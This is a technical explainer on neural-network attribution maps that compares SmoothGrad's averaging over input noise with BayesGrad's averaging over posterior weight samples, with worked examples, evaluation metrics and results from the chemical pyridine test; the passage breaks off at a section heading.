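# Averaging attribution maps over posterior samples of network weights, compared with averaging over input noise

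## Attribution maps and uncertain weights

An attribution map scores each feature of an input by how much it influences a chosen output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is usually the score for one class, so the map forms a heatmap over the image. Such heatmaps can expose a classifier that is right for the wrong reason. In the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, a watermark is correlated with the class "horse", and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) presents heatmaps showing that the horse score depends on the watermark.

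The simplest attribution maps are noisy, with high scores on pixels that look randomly chosen. One remedy, SmoothGrad (2017), averages the maps for many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Another, BayesGrad (2018), averages maps for the same input over many plausible settings of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The gradient map and three relatives

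Write $f(x)$ for the chosen output at input $x$. The gradient map is the vector of derivatives

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

so each score is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put. Take a toy network with two features,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2,$$

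where ReLU, the commonest building block of image classifiers for many years, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (2, 1) the output is 4 and the gradient map is (3, −2). A small increase in the first feature raises the output at three times its own rate, and a small increase in the second lowers it at twice its own rate. Many papers drop the signs and show (3, 2). That choice matters once one averages maps, since +3 and −3 cancel in a signed average and reinforce each other in a magnitude average.

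Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which gives (6, −2) here. These scores add up to the output, 4, but only because the toy network has no constant terms. In general, the scores need not sum to the output.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, meant to represent "nothing there", to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the result by $x - x'$. Its scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With the baseline (0, 0) it gives (6, −2) again. With the baseline (0, 1) it gives (3, 0), so the second feature's score drops to zero even though the network and the input are the same. The method was designed to handle saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1, so a gradient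 map taken there makes the feature look irrelevant. Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) splits the output value among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the split layer by layer down to the input, keeping the total constant. In the toy network, the basic rule gives the same answer as gradient times input. The many variants of LRP use different splitting rules.

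Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients all depend on a reference point, whether or not it is explicit. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions on handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same digits shifted down by 1, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. The gradient maps for the two networks matched exactly. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks, but Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image. A fair comparison between averaging over posterior samples and averaging over input noise therefore has to use the same base method and baseline for both.

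### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

In the toy network, the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ determines whether the ReLU is on. At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.03 and the gradient map is (3, −2). At (0.99, 1) the output is 1.00 and the map is (0, 1). The prediction changes by only 0.03, but the first feature's score falls from 3 to 0 and the second's changes sign.

A real ReLU network has many such switches. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that each pattern of on and off units defines a region of input space where the slope is constant. The slope jumps at the borders between regions. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed this effect with a photograph in *SmoothGrad*. They moved the image along a short line in input space whose two ends look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. The derivatives with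 respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel still varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the map.

Researchers disagree about what the swings mean. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that they were "essentially meaningless local variations", but granted that the noise might be faithful, with scattered pixels really being central to the decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise describes the swings as often being artifacts of piecewise linearity. The best evidence that the noise is faithful comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded off, and measured how much fine detail the gradient maps contained. On three image collections, one of them at two resolutions,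 sharper corners produced grainier maps on average. So the grain belongs to the function the network computes, and a smoothed map describes a somewhat different function. The experiment does not settle whether the small variations in that function matter to the classification.

Jumps in the gradient are becoming less common. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that smooth activation functions are now the norm in new architectures. Their gradients change continuously but can still change fast.

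Gradient maps also depend on randomness in training. Suppose that the two features are equal in every training example and the right answer is always twice their value. The functions $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then fit the data equally well, with gradient maps (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the random starting weights determine which function, or mixture of them, the network learns. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so many image classifiers with different gradient maps can fit the same training photographs about equally well.

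There is less direct evidence on this point. Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated their training with ten random seeds per dataset and found that the graininess of the maps varied, which they believe is due to the starting weights. This result doesn't show whether the maps also highlighted different pixels. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compares gradients before and after training and finds that they are uncorrelated and that the gradients after training are at least ten times larger. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, that a map just shows leftover random weights, but it doesn't show how much the maps of two trained networks differ when their starting weights differ.

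### From one set of weights to a distribution

Bayesian statistics describes this freedom as uncertainty about the weights. Let $f_W$ be the network with weights $W$, and $D$ the training data. The prior $p(W)$ is a probability distribution over weights before anyone has seen the data; a common choice is a bell curve around zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid W)$ measures how well a given setting fits. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

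$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{\int p(D \mid W')\,p(W')\,dW'}.$$

In the example with equal features, the posterior lies along the line of weight pairs that add up to 2. With a Gaussian prior, its density is highest at (1, 1) and falls towards (2, 0) and (0, 2) and beyond. A posterior sample is one full setting of the weights drawn from this distribution, so it defines a working network.

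Ordinary training instead produces a point-estimate network, with a single setting $\hat W$ of the weights. As Bykov and colleagues explain in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, minimising the usual loss functions and penalties amounts to searching for the $W$ that maximises $\log p(D \mid W) + \log p(W)$, the peak of the posterior. Using only $\hat W$ treats the posterior as if all its probability were at that peak.

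A Bayesian prediction uses every setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid f_W(x))\,p(W \mid D)\,dW \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid f_{W_m}(x)),$$

where $W_1, \dots, W_M$ are posterior samples. Doing the same with the raw outputs gives the mean function,

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p(W \mid D)}[f_W(x)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_{W_m}(x).$$

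If $f_W$ returns class probabilities, the two coincide. Most attribution maps, however, explain the unnormalised class scores from which those probabilities are computed. Averaging the scores gives a different function from averaging the probabilities, so a paper needs to state which average it uses. Nobody can compute the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule for networks of useful size, so the samples come from approximations such as dropout.

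Now let $A(x, W)$ stand for the map that a chosen base method gives for input $x$ and weights $W$. In this notation, close to the one that Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) use in *NoiseGrad*, input-space averaging is

$$\bar A_{\text{input}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[A(x + \varepsilon, \hat W)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A(x + \varepsilon_n, \hat W)$$

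and weight-space averaging is

$$\bar A_{\text{weight}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p(W \mid D)}\big[A(x, W)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A(x, W_m).$$

The first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and holds the weights at $\hat W$. The second holds the input fixed and samples the weights from the posterior. The user chooses $\sigma$, whereas the data and the prior determine the spread of the posterior, at least in principle. Both formulas average maps, which is different from averaging the weights first and then computing a single map, $A(x, \mathbb{E}[W])$. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* uses that single map as its baseline.

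### Scoring maps without a true explanation

It is hard to judge whether averaging has improved a map, because there is no correct map to compare it with. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a true explanation would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision, which is what the map is supposed to supply. Researchers instead measure properties that a good map ought to have.

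Localisation tests measure how much the high scores concentrate on the object that determines the label, using an outline (a mask) of that object. One measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random pixel inside the mask has a higher score than a random pixel outside it, with ties counted as half, so an uninformative map gets 0.5. Another, relevance mass accuracy, comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). For maps without negative values, it is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image. A uniform map gets the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so 0.25 may be no better than chance. The two measures can differ widely. If the object covers 100 pixels and a map puts all its score on one of them, the mass accuracy is 1, but the AUC is only 0.505 because the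 other 99 pixels tie with the background.

Both measures assume that the network bases its decision on the object. Arras and colleagues describe classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and found a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. An accurate map of such a classifier would highlight the grass and so would score poorly on localisation. To avoid this problem, researchers use artificial images whose background carries no information. Arras and colleagues rendered solid shapes on a plain grey surface and posed questions about them. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, using the same mix of photographs for every digit. They reported localisation scores for that set because there is no guarantee that a network ignores the background of natural photographs.

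Even then, a map may fall on the object without reflecting how the network decides. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The gradient map changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, kept producing the same picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a repeat of the test on newer code and models, in which one version of LRP on the image network VGG-16 still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with its original map after full randomisation. A method that mostly traces the outlines in a picture can score well on localisation but reveal little about the network.

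Faithfulness correlation tests the network itself. In the definition of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, one picks many random subsets $S$ of a fixed number of features, replaces each subset with a baseline value $b$, and computes

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} A_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow b})\Big),$$

the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output. The *NoiseGrad* experiments used 100 subsets of 32 pixels, painted black. An image with 32 black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may reflect the strangeness of the image and not the importance of the pixels. The measure also favours some base methods. For a linear function and a baseline of zero, gradient times input predicts every drop exactly and the plain gradient generally does not, which supports the advice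 of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, to compare the two types separately. Signs matter as well. The *NoiseGrad* scores use absolute values, so a pixel whose removal raises the output counts as if its removal lowered it. And with weight samples in play there is a choice of $f$: a map can be faithful to the mean function and less so to the point-estimate network.

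Other definitions of faithfulness exist, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the observation that they conflict. Scoring well under one of them is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures stability. It is the largest change in the map over all inputs within a small distance $r$ of the original:

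$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|A(y, W) - A(x, W)\|.$$

Lower values of this measure are better, but a map that is the same for every input, and therefore worthless, gets the best possible value, zero. Dividing all the attribution scores by ten also divides the measure by ten, so comparisons need maps on a common scale. In practice, people try a handful of nearby inputs (ten in *NoiseGrad*) and take the largest change, which can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it.

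Sparseness measures how few features carry the map. The usual measure is the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,a_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i},$$

which is 0 when all features score the same and close to 1 when a single feature among many has everything. A sparse map is easier to read, though it may be sparse in the wrong place. Averaging tends to hurt this measure. Bhatt and colleagues, who use entropy for the same purpose, give the smallest possible case: the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) are each as simple as a map can be, and their average, (−0.5, 0.5), is as spread out as two features allow.

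## Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad starts from a trained network, one input and a chosen output. It has two settings, the noise level and the number of copies $n$. Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a fraction of the gap between the largest and smallest values in the input, so for an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, 10% noise means a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1. The procedure is:

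1. For every feature, draw a random number from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to that feature.
2. Compute the gradient map of the chosen output at this noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ maps.
4. Average the maps, feature by feature.

The weights stay fixed, and so does the output being explained. A map for "gazelle" uses the gazelle score even on noisy copies that the network would label as something else. The method needs no retraining, but it requires inputs that can be changed by small amounts, so it doesn't apply directly to words.

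Smilkov and colleagues average the signed derivatives and decide afterwards whether to show absolute values. For photographs they found absolute values clearer, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones. Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different map from taking them afterwards. For example, the toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ has an input at (1, 1), exactly where the ReLU switches. Half of the noisy copies give the map (3, −2) and the other half give (0, 1). The signed average is (1.5, −0.5), so the first feature's score is three times the second's in absolute value. Averaging the absolute values instead gives (1.5, 1.5), so the two features score equally.

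### The 2017 experiments and today's settings

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives vary sharply with changes in the input too small to see. If so, the derivative at any single point means little, and a local average is more informative. That average can't be computed exactly for an input with thousands of features, so they estimated it by averaging the derivatives over random noisy copies of the input.

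"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tested this method on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for handwritten digits. The results were judged by eye. Noise of 10 to 20% gave the best balance between a sharp map and one that kept the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied by image. Averaging over more noisy copies of an image gave smoother maps, with little visible change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background.

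Smilkov and colleagues also added noise to the training images, a common way to prevent overfitting. That alone sharpened the plain gradient maps. Training with noise and then averaging over noisy copies gave the most coherent maps of the four combinations.

Recent papers mostly keep the 2017 settings, often with noise at the lower end of the range. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 10% noise and 50 copies, as does *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026). *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies and a standard deviation of 0.1. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps 20% noise and 50 copies, and in its example the map settled at around 50 to 70 copies.

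Zhou and colleagues also found that this much noise pushed 12.6% of pixel values across 1,000 ImageNet photographs outside the range that real images can take. They blame these values for the grain that remains after averaging. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel less noise the closer its value is to either end of the range. At their recommended setting, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range and a pure black or white one gets none, so the average is 11% if pixel values are spread evenly. Any advantage over SmoothGrad at 20% could therefore come partly from using less noise overall.

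*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) addresses the variation in ideal noise level between images. Its method also averages over noisy copies, and one variant picks, for each image, the largest noise level that keeps the expected class score at 95% or more of its original value.

Their measurements partly support the visual verdict of 2017. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet images by the size of their attribution scores, restored or removed pixels in that order, and tracked the class score of a ResNet-50 network. On the resulting scale, where higher is better, plain gradients got 0.021, Integrated Gradients 0.080 and SmoothGrad 0.165. The share of positive attribution that fell on the object rose from 0.49 for plain gradients to 0.57 for SmoothGrad. But when Murphy and Shrestha tested whether the signed scores predicted the rise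 or fall in output after removing random sets of pixels, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both came out indistinguishable from zero. Averaging helped to find the pixels that matter, but not to tell which way they push. (That test suits methods that multiply by the input better than it suits gradients.)

Using the signs of attribution scores can reverse a comparison between methods. When Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by positive scores only, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020 while Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.076. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients*, two tests restore pixels in descending order of attribution, and SmoothGrad came last of six methods on both tests for all six networks, possibly for the same reason.

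### The gradient of a blurred function

The average has an exact interpretation. Define the blurred function as the average output over all noisy copies,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[f(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi_\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the Gaussian noise. The density doesn't depend on $x$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ affects only $f$:

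$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi_\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The right-hand side is the map that SmoothGrad approaches as $n$ grows. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states as a proposition that SmoothGrad on $f$ is the plain gradient map of a different model, $f$ convolved with Gaussian noise. Moving the derivative inside the integral is valid for a ReLU network because its output is continuous, its slopes are bounded and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing on a border between regions. It would fail for a function with jumps, such as a hard step. The step has slope zero on both sides, so its average gradient is zero, but the blurred step rises, so its gradient is not zero everywhere.

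In the toy network, the inputs (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) had the maps (3, −2) and (0, 1). The ReLU is on in a noisy copy with probability $p = \Phi\big((x_1-x_2)/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected map is $(3p,\ 1-3p)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the two maps become (1.58, −0.58) and (1.42, −0.42), which removes the jump. At (2, 1), where either feature alone would have to change by ten standard deviations to reach the border, the map is still (3, −2) to many decimal places.

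Both new maps are gradients of $f_\sigma$. Neither is a gradient of the toy network at any input, since the network's only gradients are (3, −2) and (0, 1). The identity also requires averaging signed gradients, because the average of their magnitudes is generally not the gradient of $f_\sigma$. For example, when $f(x) = |x|$, the blurred function is flat at zero and the signed average there is 0, but the magnitude average is 1.

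### The same map from function values

There is a second formula for this map that uses no gradients. Substituting $z = x + \varepsilon$ moves $x$ out of $f$ and into the density:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz.$$

The derivative now falls on the Gaussian, and $\nabla_x \varphi_\sigma(z-x) = \frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$. Therefore

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

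This is a form of Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. Because the noise has mean zero, the expectation is also the covariance between the noise and the output. A feature scores high if the output tends to be higher when the noise increases that feature. The formula works for a model that returns only outputs, such as one behind a web interface. It also gives the right slope for the blurred step.

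Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used the lemma to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of the input. Their continuous version, C-LIME, draws the altered inputs $a$ from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad and fits a linear function by least squares:

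$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}_a\big[(f(a) - w^\top a - b)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives $w = \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))/\sigma^2$, which is the formula above. So the expected SmoothGrad map is the slope of the best linear approximation to the network over Gaussian perturbations of the input. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) note in *GLIME* that this map approaches the plain gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero.

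The equality holds in expectation. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with small networks on one simulated and two business datasets, with 2 to 15 features, and the two methods gave nearly the same maps from about 100 samples. But a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and a least-squares fit with fewer samples than that has no unique solution, whereas an average of 50 gradients is already usable.

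The equality also does not extend to the version of LIME that people usually run on images. Tan and colleagues describe that version as cutting the image into patches and randomly switching each one on or off, with a reference such as black replacing the patches that are off. It also weights the samples by their closeness to the original and penalises large coefficients. Its samples lie far from the original image and always in the direction of the reference, so its linear fit describes a different neighbourhood.

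### How fast the smoothed map can change

Suppose that the gradient of $f$ never has a length greater than $G$. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The two maps average the same gradients over Gaussian clouds centred on $x$ and $y$. If the centres are close compared with $\sigma$, the clouds almost coincide, and so do the averages. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound of this form, but their proof drops a factor of 2, so the constant should be $G/\sigma$ instead of $G/(2\sigma)$. For example, the slope of $|x|$ never exceeds 1 in size, but its smoothed slope changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at zero, which is more than the stated bound of $0.5/\sigma$.

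Wang and colleagues give another bound, with the constant $2F/\sigma^2$, for outputs that are at most $F$ in magnitude. It suits class probabilities, where $F = 1$, and does not require the gradient to be bounded.

This is a gain for a ReLU network, because the raw map jumps at region borders and cannot satisfy such a bound. But the guarantee is weak for images. Each smoothed map has length at most $G$, so two of them differ by at most $2G$, and the first bound adds nothing once the inputs are more than $2\sigma$ apart. With 10% noise, that distance is 0.2. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one brightness step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image by about 1.5.

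The bound applies to the expected map, but maps averaged over 50 copies with fresh noise differ somewhat between runs on the same image. More noise tightens the bound but moves the blurred function further from the network, so a map can change slowly and still be wrong.

Experiments are better evidence that smoothed maps are stable in practice. Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would distort the map without changing the predicted class. On three image datasets, smoothed maps withstood these attacks better, by most measures, than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

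### Fluctuations or the decision boundary

The identity holds whatever the reason for the improvement, so it doesn't show which noisy copies make the average useful. According to the 2017 account, averaging helps because the copies' small fluctuations cancel. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues offer a rival explanation, suggesting that SmoothGrad also collects gradients from near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes and the output is steepest. They found that 10 to 20% noise was enough to push images across this boundary, and that accuracy dropped significantly.

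For example, suppose a two-class network computes a score $z$ and converts it to the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 6$, the probability is 99.8% and its slope with respect to $z$ is 0.0025. At the decision boundary, $z = 0$, the slope is 0.25, a hundred times steeper. If one noisy copy of the input in twenty falls on the boundary and the rest stay at $z = 6$, that copy contributes about five times as much to the average slope as the other nineteen combined.

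The argument is less clear for the unnormalised scores that most maps explain, because the score $z$ need not be steeper near the boundary. The networks in the *NoiseGrad* experiments output such scores from a final linear layer.

The evidence for the boundary account is mostly indirect. Besides the drop in accuracy, Bykov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad usually did best at 20% noise, the top of the recommended range. When they added noise to the weights instead, localisation improved until the models had lost about 5% of their accuracy, then declined. Both findings fit the idea that maps benefit from noisy copies near the boundary, but they also fit the simpler explanation that stronger smoothing helps until it destroys the signal.

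The size of the noise is a problem for the narrowest form of the 2017 account. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuations along a line whose end point came from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but they recommend noise at least ten times larger. Either the derivatives also fluctuate over longer distances, or something besides cancelling tiny fluctuations contributes to the effect. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

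The result on training with noise, however, weakly favours cancellation. A network trained on noisy images should misclassify fewer noisy copies, leaving fewer gradients to collect from across the boundary, yet averaging still improved the maps of those networks. The evidence is weak because the improvement was judged by eye and such a network still has a boundary. A direct test would discard the copies whose predicted class changes and check whether the averaged map gets worse. The two accounts are compatible, and how much each contributes probably depends on the noise level and on whether the map explains a score or a probability.

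### Faults that averaging leaves in place

SmoothGrad works with any base attribution method, but Kindermans and colleagues showed that it inherits that method's faults. In their test with two equivalent digit classifiers, SmoothGrad's maps for the two networks matched if and only if the base method's own maps did.

For gradient times input, a line of algebra shows why. If the second network takes inputs shifted by $m$, its averaged map is

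$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[(x+m+\varepsilon)\odot\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[(x+\varepsilon)\odot\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] + m\odot\nabla f_\sigma(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The last term is the discrepancy. It is the same for every noisy copy except for the gradient it multiplies, so more copies only estimate it more precisely.

Averaging over input noise also leaves saturation largely in place. For Sarpong and Commey's example, $1 - e^{-5x}$, averaging with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises the slope at $x = 1$ only from 0.034 to 0.056, so the feature still looks unimportant.

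Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies of an input also made Guided Backpropagation's maps more coherent. This coherence can mislead, because the maps barely change when random weights replace the learned ones, and averaging many of them can't restore the missing information about what the network learned.

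## Averaging over posterior samples of the weights

Input noise suits photographs, because a slightly noisy photograph still looks like a photograph, but it suits molecules less well. A network that predicts toxicity reads a molecule as a graph with one node per atom, and represents each type of atom by a vector of learned numbers. Adding noise to the vector for nitrogen gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any element. *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason to vary the weights instead of the input.

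Their main reason was scarce data. Chemical datasets are often small or unbalanced, and adding or removing a few training examples can change the weights a network learns. Tox21, a public collection of compounds labeled for 12 kinds of toxicity, is typical. The share of positive examples ranges from 2.9% to 15.5% depending on the kind of toxicity, according to *Uncertainty quantification of molecular property prediction using Bayesian neural network models* (2019). With so few positive examples, many settings of the weights fit about equally well, and the attribution map from any one of them may depend heavily on chance.

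### The BayesGrad algorithm

Write $\phi_i$ for the vector of atom $i$ and $f(\phi; W)$ for the chosen output. BayesGrad works as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the weights, $W_m$, from an approximate posterior. Akita and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each atom's vector.
3. Take the length (norm) of each gradient, so that every atom gets a single non-negative number.
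4. Repeat until there are $M$ samples, and average the lengths atom by atom.

In one formula, the score of atom $i$ is

$$\bar s_i = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p(W \mid D)}\left[\left\|\frac{\partial f(\phi; W)}{\partial \phi_i}\right\|\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\frac{\partial f(\phi; W_m)}{\partial \phi_i}\right\|.$$

Akita and colleagues also ran SmoothGrad on the atom vectors for comparison. They again averaged lengths instead of signed derivatives, so their "SmoothGrad" results are for a variant of that method.

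A length can't show whether an atom raises or lowers the output, so where that mattered, BayesGrad used a signed score instead, $(\phi_i - b_i)^\top \partial f/\partial \phi_i$, which is gradient times input with a baseline $b$. With a baseline of zero, this score was used to explain predictions of how well compounds dissolve in water. The maps gave a positive score to an amine group, which attracts water, and negative scores to benzene rings, which repel it. In a toxicity example, BayesGrad highlighted the part of the compound Tyrphostin 9 that laboratory work had already shown to be essential for its effect on mitochondria. These maps agree with known chemistry, but they are hand-picked examples with no plain gradient maps for comparison, so they don't show that averaging helped.

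### The pyridine test

Tox21 records whether a compound is toxic, but not which atoms are responsible. To know which atoms determine the label, Akita and colleagues replaced the toxicity labels with one for whether the molecule contains pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. This gave 760 positive and 10,997 negative training compounds. A good map should give its highest scores to the atoms in the ring.

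They tested the maps on the 28 validation molecules that contain pyridine. For each molecule, they selected atoms in descending order of score and tracked precision, the share of selected atoms that belong to a ring, and recall, the share of ring atoms selected so far. They summarised the result as the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

A network trained on all the data recognised pyridine almost perfectly, and every method located the ring well. Akita and colleagues created a harder case by drawing 30 random subsets of 1,000 compounds and training one network on each. A subset of that size contains about 65 compounds with pyridine on average. BayesGrad used 100 weight samples, and SmoothGrad used 100 copies with added noise of standard deviation 0.15.

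| Method | Mean area | Standard deviation across the 30 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.506 | 0.044 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged lengths) | 0.514 | 0.042 |
| BayesGrad | 0.544 | 0.019 |
| Input noise and weight samples together | 0.536 | 0.028 |

(The curve starts at the top tenth of the atoms, so even a perfect map would score well below 1.)

BayesGrad's lead over SmoothGrad is 0.030. Assuming the scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.008, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of training subsets. SmoothGrad's lead of 0.008 over the plain gradient is smaller than its standard error of 0.011. Combining the two kinds of averaging did not improve on BayesGrad alone.

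The drop in standard deviation may matter more than the rise in the mean. The plain gradient's score varied considerably depending on which 1,000 compounds the network was trained on. Averaging over weight samples more than halved that variation, as one would expect if the averaging removes chance effects of training.

Still, this is one synthetic task. The test used the same 28 molecules for all 30 networks, so training more networks would not show whether the result carries over to other molecules, let alone to photographs. The label depends on a single compact ring, whereas real toxicity can depend on several parts of a molecule. A network might also recognise pyridine from the nitrogen and its neighbours alone, in which case a faithful map would score lower for ignoring the rest of the ring. The test also has no control with arbitrary random changes to the weights, so it can't separate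 the effect of approximating the posterior from the effect of perturbing the weights at random.

### The map of the mean function

SmoothGrad's expected map is the gradient of a blurred function. Averaging over weights has a similar interpretation, which Bykov and colleagues set out in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (first posted in 2021, published in a journal in September 2025).

Suppose that the base method has the form $A(x, W) = T_x[f_W]$, where $T_x$ takes a function and returns a map at $x$. Two conditions must hold. $T_x$ has to be linear, meaning that $T_x[af + bg] = a\,T_x[f] + b\,T_x[g]$ for any functions $f$ and $g$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$. It also must not depend on the weights except through the function $f_W$. Then, for any samples $W_1, \dots, W_M$,

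$$T_x\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_{W_m}\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T_x[f_{W_m}].$$

The left side is the map of the mean function, and the right side is the mean of the maps. The proof consists of applying linearity to the sum. The version for the whole posterior,

$$T_x\big[\mathbb{E}_W[f_W]\big] = \mathbb{E}_W\big[T_x[f_W]\big],$$

also requires exchanging $T_x$ with an integral. For gradients this is safe if the steepest slope of $f_W$ near $x$ has a finite average over the posterior. In practice the samples are finite in number, and the simple version is enough.

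In the earlier example, two features are always equal in the training data. If the samples are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The mean function is $x_1 + x_2$, and its gradient is also (1, 1). The average map is therefore correct for the mean function, even though neither sampled network uses both features.

The exchange rule also saves memory. Bykov and colleagues point out that explaining the mean function directly would require holding every sampled network and its intermediate results in memory at once. With the rule, one can load a sample, compute its map, add it to a running total and discard the sample before loading the next.

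### Methods that satisfy the rule

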